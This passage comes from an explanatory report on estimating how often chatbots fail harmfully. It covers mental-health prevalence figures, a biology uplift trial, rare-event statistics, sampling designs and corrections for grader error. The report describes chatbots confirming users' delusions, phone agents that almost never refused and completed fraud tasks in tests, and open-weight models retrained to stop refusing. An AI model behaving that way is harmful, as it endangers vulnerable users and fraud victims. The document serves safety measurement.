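Many failures involve no attacker. For example, a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts may tell a chatbot so, and the chatbot may confirm the delusion. For failures like this, the attempt rate becomes the rate at which such situations arise, and the success rate becomes the share of those situations that the model handles badly.

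Repetition raises the risk even when nobody is trying to get past a refusal. If a model mishandled 1% of messages from distressed users and each message carried the same risk, someone who wrote 50 such messages would have a 39% chance of getting at least one bad reply. The people who send the most such messages are likely to be those who depend on the chatbot most.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT from October 2025, some of which appeared earlier, are estimates of how often such occasions arise:

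| What the conversation shows | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count some people twice. OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that small changes in measurement can noticeably move figures this low.

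Windows Central, in *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, applied the 0.07% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people. The article described them as turning to the chatbot for mental health help, but OpenAI had counted users who showed possible signs of illness, whether or not they wanted help. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

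OpenAI compared the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The middle columns below give the share of responses that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, and the last column gives OpenAI's estimate of how much that share fell in real use.

| Area | August version, difficult tests | October version, difficult tests | Reduction in difficult tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
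|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

Multiplying the 0.07% of users by the 8% of bad responses would not give a prevalence, because OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). This selection also lowers the older model's score, which may partly explain why two of the three improvements look larger in the tests than in real use.

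The estimates from real use are closer to what the chain requires, but OpenAI published only the relative reductions in bad responses. A 65% reduction could mean that bad responses fell from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. Outsiders therefore have estimates of how often these conversations occur and how much the model improved, but can't calculate how many people in distress still get a bad response.

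### From an answer to a harm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a randomized trial of what people can do with a model's answers. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease.

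All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial mostly tests what novices can do with answers once they have them.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). A harm rate should include only damage that the model's answer helped to cause. Without the internet group for comparison, a reader might attribute all four completions in the AI group to the models, although people completed the tasks at least as often without AI.

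The models had done very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but that didn't carry over to the laboratory. They gave step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For this kind of harm, then, getting a dangerous answer from a model may be far from enough to produce a dangerous result.

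The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help at all. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

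None of this can show what newer models would do. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors in DNA sequences, which were one of the main obstacles for their participants. They also caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist might get more out of the same answers than a novice. On the other hand, the participants received a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to find the equipment and materials.

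A successful attack is much closer to causing harm when the model can act, because the user doesn't have to carry out the misuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone, and counted a success only if the agent carried out the misuse in a live app. Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the tasks and almost never refused. Fraud was among the easiest kinds of misuse, because it often consists of ordinary actions such as sending a message. The researchers intercepted the final action, so the tests caused no damage, and a real victim would still have had to believe the message.

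### Why harm is the hardest to observe

A developer can find attempts and successes in its own logs, but the harm usually happens after the logged conversation ends. If a user copies a phishing email that the assistant wrote, the logs don't show who receives it. The victim may not notice the theft for weeks and probably never learns that an AI model wrote the email. Even a bank that investigates the loss has no simple way to trace it to one conversation among 100 million.

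Some harms don't involve an identifiable bad answer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbots and mental health, describes users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people although the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. A grader that checks one message at a time could label every reply acceptable and miss the harm.

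It can also be impossible to say how much the chatbot contributed. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the main cause of the illness. The report calls for studies that follow whole populations over time, which could show how often such harms occur.

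The available records are much more selective. Three Danish researchers searched the notes of psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to the psychology news site PsyPost, they found mentions in 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that 38 of the patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions worsened.

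The records covered about 54,000 patients, of whom 38 is 0.07%. That figure can't be used as a harm rate because nobody knows how many of those patients used a chatbot, and a case could appear only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Dividing by the 126 patients instead gives 30%, which is no better as a harm rate because clinicians are probably more likely to note chatbot use when it seems to be causing trouble. Aarhus University's *New research*, the announcement of the study, calls the recorded cases the tip of the iceberg and reports that such notes became more common over time. More harm would produce that increase, but so would more patients using chatbots or more clinicians asking about them.

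Incident databases add another layer of selection. The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents. It lists the Danish study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so one "incident" represents 38 patients. The entry's AI-generated summary describes a study of 54,000 patients, a figure readers could mistake for the number harmed.

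A database like this records only some of the harms that occur, and it doesn't record the total number of conversations. Suppose that the number of entries about chatbots doubles in a year. The harm per conversation fell by half if people used chatbots four times as much and journalists reported the same share of harms, but it didn't change if usage stayed the same and journalists reported twice the share. Like a red team's transcript, an entry is therefore little evidence of how often a harm occurs. Entries are still useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for, and a developer can then search its logs for conversations that might lead to them.

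## Estimating a rare rate from a sample of conversations

The imaginary assistant in the first example fails in 1.5 of every million conversations, or 150 times a week. A real developer has to estimate this rate. The most direct way is to draw conversations at random from the logs, have a grader label each one, and divide the number of failures by the number of conversations sampled. Graders make mistakes, which need their own correction, but we can assume for now that every label is right. Even then, most samples of a practical size contain no failures.

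### When the sample contains no failures

If each conversation independently has a probability p of containing the failure, the chance that a sample of n conversations contains none is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

The expected number of failures in the sample is np. At a rate of 1.5 per million, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 0.15 failures on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 86%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs about 2 million conversations, which makes np about 3 and the chance of seeing none e⁻³, or about 5%.

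The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when a sample contains no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of samples of size n would contain a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a certain complication and were tempted to report their risk as zero.

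For a sample of 100,000 conversations, the upper limit is 30 per million, 20 times the assistant's true rate. The developer could rule out more than 3,000 failures a week but could not distinguish 150 from zero. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models have so many users that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

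The limit of 3/n is easy to misuse as an estimate. If the same 100,000 conversations contain one case of a different failure, its estimated rate is 10 per million. A developer who enters the limit of 30 per million as the rate for the failure that never appeared will rank it as three times as common as the one that did. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, companies following the guidance apply the rule of three to the earlier trials instead of calculating a frequency from voluntary reports. The resulting limit can make a side effect look more common than it is.

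*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the data with whatever else is known about the rate. Suppose the developer expects a rate of about 1.5 per million from experience with earlier models, and gives that expectation as much weight as an observation of 3 failures in 2 million conversations. Adding 100,000 conversations with no failures changes the estimate to 3 in 2.1 million, or 1.4 per million. The sample rightly has little effect, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the new model behaves like the earlier ones.

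### Intervals for small counts

Suppose the developer pays for a million labels and the grader finds two failures. The estimate is 2 per million. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.8 to 4.8 per million, although a rate cannot be negative.

The textbook 95% interval also contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example in which the true rate is 0.5%. The interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% of the time with a sample of 592. At 592, the interval for a sample with exactly one event ends just below 0.5%, so it no longer contains the true rate.

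Two other intervals work better for rare events. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate at which the observed count would not be too surprising. If the sample contains two failures, the lower end is the rate at which a sample of the same size would contain two or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. With x failures in n conversations, the lower end is the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the upper end is the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. Standard statistical software can calculate both.

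The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a weak prior assumption that acts like half a failure and half a non-failure added to the data. Its ends are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a single distribution, Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). For a sample of one million conversations, the two methods give these 95% intervals:

| Failures found | Clopper–Pearson, per million | Jeffreys, per million |
|---|---|---|
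| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.11 to 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.42 to 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 1.9 to 11.0 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |

(In the top row, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 3.7 instead of 3 because the method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.)

95% Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Brown and colleagues call them "wastefully conservative" and generally prefer shorter intervals such as Jeffreys. But they find the Jeffreys upper limit too low when the sample contains no failures, so they use the Clopper–Pearson limit instead. For a dangerous failure, guaranteed coverage is probably worth a wider interval.

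With either method, two failures in a million conversations leave the rate very uncertain. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 24 to 720 failures a week.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures found, so a large sample with few failures still gives an imprecise estimate. To get within about 50% of the true rate, the developer needs roughly 15 failures. At a rate of 1.5 per million, that means reading 10 million conversations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar figure for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may require about a million samples, which would include ten occurrences on average.

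Detecting a change in the failure rate is harder than estimating the rate itself. If a fix halves the assistant's failure rate, the expected number of failures in a sample of a million conversations falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The sample taken after the fix would still contain at least as many failures as the one taken before it about 45% of the time.

### Several failures from one user

These calculations assume that the sampled conversations are independent. If the developer picks conversations one at a time from the whole week's log, the intervals are valid for that week even if a few people account for most of the failures. The intervals are too narrow if the developer picks users and reads everything they wrote, because people repeat requests that worked, and a person with one failed conversation is more likely to have others. Reading all the traffic from a single hour causes the same problem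 if a campaign is sending many near-identical requests during that hour.

Suppose the developer picks 1% of the assistant's 20 million weekly users and reads all their conversations, about a million in total. The sample contains 1.5 failures on average, but the chance of finding any depends on how many people the failures are spread across:

| Who meets the 150 failures | Chance that the sample contains none | Estimated rate if one affected user is in the sample |
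|---|---|---|
| 150 people, once each | 22% | 1 per million |
| 30 people, five times each | 74% | 5 per million |
| 3 people, 50 times each | 97% | 50 per million |

If three people cause all the failures, the developer will almost certainly see no failures in the sample. If any do appear, the developer will probably overestimate the rate by a factor of 33.

The rule of three still works if the developer applies it to users. With no affected users among 200,000, the upper limit is 15 per million users, or 300 people. If each of them encounters the failure five times a week, that makes 1,500 failures, or 15 per million conversations. This is five times the limit the developer would get by treating the million conversations as independent.

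When the sample does contain failures, a common correction is the clustered standard error. Its square is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

N is the number of conversations, y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, ȳ is the average of y, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different conversations from the same user. Each ordered pair in which both conversations failed adds almost 1, and the other pairs add almost nothing. If a sample of a million conversations contains two failures, both from one user, the correction doubles the squared standard error, which multiplies the standard error by about 1.4.

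This correction is unreliable when there is little data. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on simulated model evaluations with up to 100 questions, where groups of questions shared a topic. The usual intervals were too narrow with or without the correction. The same warning should apply to a log sample with only two failures, even if it contains a million conversations.

A simple alternative is to count affected users and multiply by the number of failures each one meets. If a million conversations include one affected user, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.03 to 5.6 affected users per million conversations. If every affected user meets the failure twice, the interval for failures is about 0.05 to 11 per million, compared with 0.24 to 7.2 for two unrelated failures.

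Even with these corrections, one week's sample is not a reliable forecast. If a campaign caused 50 of the 150 failures and ends on Friday, next week's total could fall to 100, and a new campaign could push it well above 150. The developer needs several weeks of data to see how much the rate varies. It should also look for near-identical messages sent from different accounts, since one person can use many accounts to run a campaign.

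### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

Random sampling is inefficient because the grader spends nearly all its time on ordinary conversations. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem at Google, which wanted to measure how many YouTube videos break the platform's rules. A uniform sample was unlikely to contain enough violations, so Google used variants of importance sampling, which picks likely violations more often and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

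The simplest version is stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into parts and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the developer can afford 100,000 labels:

1. A cheap classifier scores all 100 million conversations for how likely they are to contain the failure.
2. The developer separates the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations from the remaining 99.9 million.
3. The grader reads a random 50,000 conversations from each part.
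4. The developer gives each failure a weight of one divided by its conversation's chance of selection, adds up the weights, and divides by 100 million.

The weights make the estimate correct on average. A failing conversation with a 1 in 2 chance of selection counts as two failures when the sample includes it and as zero when it does not, which averages to one. This works for any chance of selection above zero.

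Suppose the classifier is good but not perfect, and the high-scoring part contains 120 of the 150 failures:

| | High-scoring part | Low-scoring part |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 99.9 million |
| Failures | 120 | 30 |
| Conversations read | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,998 |
| Weight of each failure found | 2 | 1,998 |
| Failures expected in the sample | 60 | 0.015 |

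In about 98.5% of samples, the grader finds around 60 failures in the high-scoring part and none in the low-scoring part. The estimate is then about 60 × 2 = 120 failures a week, or 1.2 per million, which is somewhat too low. In the other 1.5%, the grader also finds a failure in the low-scoring part. That one conversation adds 1,998 to the total, raising the estimate to about 2,118 failures, or 21 per million, 14 times the true rate. The average over all possible samples is exactly 150, but hardly any sample gives an estimate close to it.

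The graded sample now contains 60 failures on average, 400 times the 0.15 expected in a uniform sample of 100,000 conversations. Yet the standard error falls only from 387 failures a week to 245, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the 30 failures that the classifier missed. If the classifier had put all 150 failures in the high-scoring part, the standard error would be about 12.

The standard error also depends on how the labels are split between the two parts. If the developer knew how many failures each part contained, it could reduce the standard error to its minimum of about 184 by reading about 94,000 low-scoring conversations and 6,000 high-scoring ones. Reading mostly high-scoring conversations finds more failures but doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of their total.

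Stratified sampling can weaken the upper limit. If the grader finds no failures among 50,000 low-scoring conversations, the rule of three allows up to 60 per million among all low-scoring conversations, or about 6,000 failures a week. A uniform sample of 100,000 with no failures would have limited the total to 3,000 a week. With the stratified sample, the developer learns much more about failures the classifier recognizes but less about those it misses.

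It is therefore better to publish the two parts separately, for example as 100 to 140 failures a week among high-scoring conversations and up to 6,000 among the rest. If a low-scoring failure turns up, the developer should keep it in the estimate, because leaving it out as a fluke would bias the estimate downward. The developer should then find out why the classifier missed it and draw a new sample with a better classifier. Adding a third part for middle scores, sampled at an intermediate rate, also helps if it catches many of the failures that would otherwise carry the largest weights.

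Skipping the low-scoring part altogether would make the estimate look much more stable. It would come out near 120 every time, but it would miss 30 failures, and no one could tell that from the sample.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Importance sampling can also give each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing items into a few parts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of each day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so a violating image counts in proportion to its views.

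Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score s. The system then draws items with a probability p proportional to

w = Cᵛ × (sᵍ + ε)

C is the number of views that day. The exponents v and g control how strongly views and risk scores affect selection. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample.

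A language model that can read text and images labels each sampled item as violating (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The estimated prevalence is

Σ (C × Y / p) ÷ Σ (C / p)

where both sums run over the sampled items. The top estimates the number of violating views, and the bottom estimates the number of all views, up to the same constant. In production, Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. The view counts then cancel, and each item's weight is roughly 1/s. An item with a score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

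The researchers compared this with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as with views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't check the estimates. But the researchers also published a simulation with 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violating. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower.

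Relying more heavily on the score narrowed the interval at first, then widened it. Raising the score's exponent from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. With an exponent of 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1. A few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the estimate, as the single low-scoring failure did for the imaginary assistant.

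Pinterest checks for this using the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 items have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² ÷ 10,099, or about 4, even though the grader read 100 items. In the simulation with an exponent of 4, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the number of labels.

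A less accurate risk score mainly makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers degraded the simulated score, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval became 27% wider with moderate degradation and 63% wider with severe degradation. The interval widened because the sample contained fewer violations. The effective sample size barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found.

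With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest's system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. These figures don't apply to rare chatbot failures. Detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day requires about 800 or 900 violating items in each day's sample, so violations in that policy area can't be very rare. If a developer got the same 11-fold improvement for the imaginary assistant, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain 1.65 failures on average, and about one sample in five would still contain none. Pinterest also needs fewer labels because many people see the same image, so one label can cover thousands of views, while each private conversation needs its own.

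A companion paper, *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), reuses the labels to compare versions of a product. It divides items into ranges by risk score, estimates the prevalence in each range from the labeled sample, and uses the logs to count each version's views in each range. Averaging these prevalences, weighted by each version's views, gives an overall prevalence for that version with no new labels. A chatbot developer could do the same for small groups of users, provided that conversations with the same score are equally likely to contain the failure in every group. A new model that fails in ways the old classifier doesn't detect would break that assumption.

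### Traffic missing from the logs

Every method so far requires each conversation to have some chance of selection. The sampling frame, the set of conversations that researchers can sample from, is often much smaller than production traffic. When Williams and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations, they included only those from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, API requests, and the coding product Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. At other companies, conversations that users deleted may be missing too.

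The conversations that a sample excludes probably differ from those it includes. Someone who wants a phishing email has a reason to use a temporary chat or delete the conversation, and someone who wants thousands of them would probably use the API. Some failures can hardly occur in the included conversations. For example, a sample without attachments will contain almost no cases of a model inventing the contents of long documents that people attach.

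Suppose the imaginary assistant's logs cover 60% of its conversations. The failure rate is 1.5 per million in the logged conversations and 15 per million in the rest, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.9 per million. A larger sample from the logs would make the estimate of the logged rate more precise but give no information about the overall rate. Even if the developer read every logged conversation, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 4.6, and its confidence interval would not reflect this error.

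The developer can at least calculate how high the failure rate in the missing traffic would have to be to change a decision. If the developer would delay a release at an overall rate of 10 per million, the missing 40% would need a rate of about 23 per million, or 15 times the logged rate. A gap that large seems unlikely for tasteless jokes, but could easily occur for phishing if most scammers use the programming interface.

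Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, have no central log of conversations. A company that hosts such a model can sample its own customers' conversations, but these may differ greatly from the ones people have on private machines. People who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to run the model privately, and they can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer doesn't know how many of these private conversations take place or which version of the model people are using.

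## Correcting a count for grader mistakes

So far, the imaginary assistant's grader has labeled every conversation correctly. Real graders miss some failures and flag some harmless conversations. Recall is the share of true failures that the grader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Suppose a language model with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% grades a full week of traffic:

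| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Harmless conversations | 100,000 | 99,899,850 | 99,999,850 |

The grader flags about 1,001 conversations per million, of which 1.35 are real failures. A developer who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate the prevalence by a factor of about 670. Although the grader is right 99.9% of the time, a grader that never flagged anything would be right more often, 99.99985% of the time.

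False alarms can multiply a count of failures by any amount, while missed failures can at most reduce it to zero. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a labeler with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate reports a prevalence about 90% too high. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts mainly to reduce false positives. The imaginary assistant's failure is almost 700 times rarer than the violations in Dobi's example, so the same false positive rate would inflate its count far more.

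### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A developer who knows the grader's error rates can work backward from the flagged share to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few lines. The flagged share q consists of the failures that the grader catches plus its false alarms:

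q = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. Rearranging gives q − f = (r − f) × θ, and therefore

θ = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the imaginary assistant, q is 1,001.35 per million and f is 1,000 per million. The difference is 1.35 per million, and dividing it by 0.899 gives the true rate of 1.5 per million. The formula fails if r equals f, because the grader then flags the same share of conversations regardless of how many failures there are.

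The correction works well for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. On a hand-checked set, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%. An error of one percentage point in the false positive rate would change the corrected rate by only about one point.

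Researchers have recently begun applying the method to language model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the flagged share. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, reports corrected rates by default for its open-ended tests. It estimates their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the model's responses and the human-labeled examples used to measure the judge's error rates.

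### When the corrected number means nothing

The correction recovered 1.5 per million only because the developer knew the false positive rate exactly. If the developer believed it was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 113 per million, and at 0.11% it would be −110 per million.

An expert could measure the grader's false positive rate by checking its labels on 100,000 harmless conversations. If the grader had flagged 100 of them, the 95% interval for this rate would run from about 0.081% to 0.122%. The corrected prevalence could then be from −240 to 210 per million. If the expert instead read 100,000 random conversations and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 30 per million, so the expert's labels are more informative without the grader.

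Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(q) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)] ÷ (r − f)²

When θ is tiny, uncertainty about recall has almost no effect in this formula, but uncertainty about the false positive rate has its full effect. An expert would have to check more than 2 billion harmless conversations to bring the standard error down to half the true rate. Reading about 2.7 million random conversations without a grader would give the same precision. Even knowing the false positive rate exactly would not be enough, because the number of false alarms in a week would vary by about 316 by chance, more than twice the number of failures.

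Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than a direct count that uses the same number of human labels, assuming that machine labels are free. For a failure this rare and a recall of 90%, the judge's false positive rate must be below about 1.1 per million. The imaginary grader's rate is about 900 times that. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of certifying that a failure rate is below a safety threshold. They found a significant gap between methods that have to estimate a judge's error rates and an ideal method that is given them.

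Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. This avoids an impossible number but biases the average estimate upward. With the false positive rate measured on 100,000 conversations, about half of the corrected estimates for the imaginary assistant would be zero, and the average would be around 45 per million, 30 times the true rate. It is better to publish the whole interval and say that the data are compatible with no failures.

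### Adding a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones, without estimating recall and the false positive rate separately. The grader labels all the conversations, and people label a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far off the grader is on average, and the developer adjusts for that:

estimate = grader's rate on all conversations + (human rate in the sample − grader's rate in the sample)

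If the human labels are right, the estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the grader is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on several real datasets. In every case, an interval based on the machine labels alone did not contain the true value.

For common failures, a grader can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. If 10% of conversations contained the failure, each human label combined with the imaginary grader would be as informative as about eight human labels alone. At 1.5 per million, the grader makes the estimate worse. According to the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), using the grader with 100,000 human labels gives a standard error of about 100 per million, compared with 3.9 per million for the human labels alone. Nearly all of the extra noise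 comes from chance variation in how many false alarms land in the human-labeled sample.

A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the grader's contribution by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays correct on average for any λ fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best λ gives about 0.0013 for the imaginary assistant. With that λ, the grader adds as much information as 120 more human labels would, added to the 100,000 the developer already has.

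The developer also has to estimate λ from the sample, and a random sample of 100,000 usually contains no failures. A sample without failures can't show whether the grader recognizes them. The usual calculation then sets λ to zero and gives an estimate of zero with a zero-width interval. The rule of three is much safer in this case.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) faced a milder version of this problem in *Pro-Active Inference*, with 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. That is about 0.16%, roughly a thousand times the imaginary assistant's failure rate. They compared several methods, each limited to labeling 2.5% of the transactions. The 95% intervals from random sampling and from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate 92% of the time. The intervals from three methods that used a model to choose which transactions to label contained it only 63% to 82% of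 the time.

The researchers suspect that confident mistakes made this worse. Their model gave 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud, so the methods rarely chose them for labeling. A sample that misses these cases gives an estimate that is too low and makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

Adding known failures to the human-labeled set doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more common in that set than in the traffic. If half of the imaginary developer's human-labeled examples were failures from red-teaming, the method's prevalence estimate would be about 5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use such a set, because it measures recall only on failures and the false positive rate only on harmless conversations. But it assumes that the grader catches red-team failures about as often as failures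 in the traffic.

### Why recall is hard to measure

A developer can measure false positives on ordinary conversations, which are plentiful. Measuring recall requires known failures, and finding 100 of them by random sampling would mean reading about 67 million conversations.

Reading conversations that the grader did not flag puts only a loose limit on how many failures it missed. If an expert reads 100,000 of them and finds no failures, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper limit of about 3,000 missed failures a week. The grader caught 135, so its recall could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%.

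Red-team examples are a biased sample of failures, so measuring recall on them instead can give the wrong figure. In an earlier example, elaborate requests caused 90 of the assistant's 150 weekly failures and blunt requests caused the other 60. Suppose a grader catches 95% of the elaborate cases and 50% of the blunt ones. A red team that collected only elaborate cases would measure a recall of 95%, but the grader's recall across all 150 failures is 77%. Dividing the roughly 116 failures it finds by 0.95 gives an estimate of 122 a week instead of 150.

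The bias can also go the other way. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic quality check on a food-ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of test conversations, and the check caught two, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). The test conversations included disproportionately many cancellations and complicated dietary requests, which tend to produce the problems the check is worst at catching, so the researchers expect it to do better on real traffic.

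In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct this, because a flagged share of zero always gives an estimate of zero or less. The language model judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations, but the final check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Recall therefore has to be measured for the whole system that produces the count, including the steps that process the judge's output.

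Human labels are imperfect too. Two people independently labeled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found 15 with defects and the other found 9, and they agreed on 8. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses the prevalence effect, in which the rarity of what people are looking for distorts their judgments. A majority vote may not help much if rarity affects everyone the same way. One remedy the researchers test is changing how many positive cases people see among the practice items that give them feedback.

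### A second look at flagged cases

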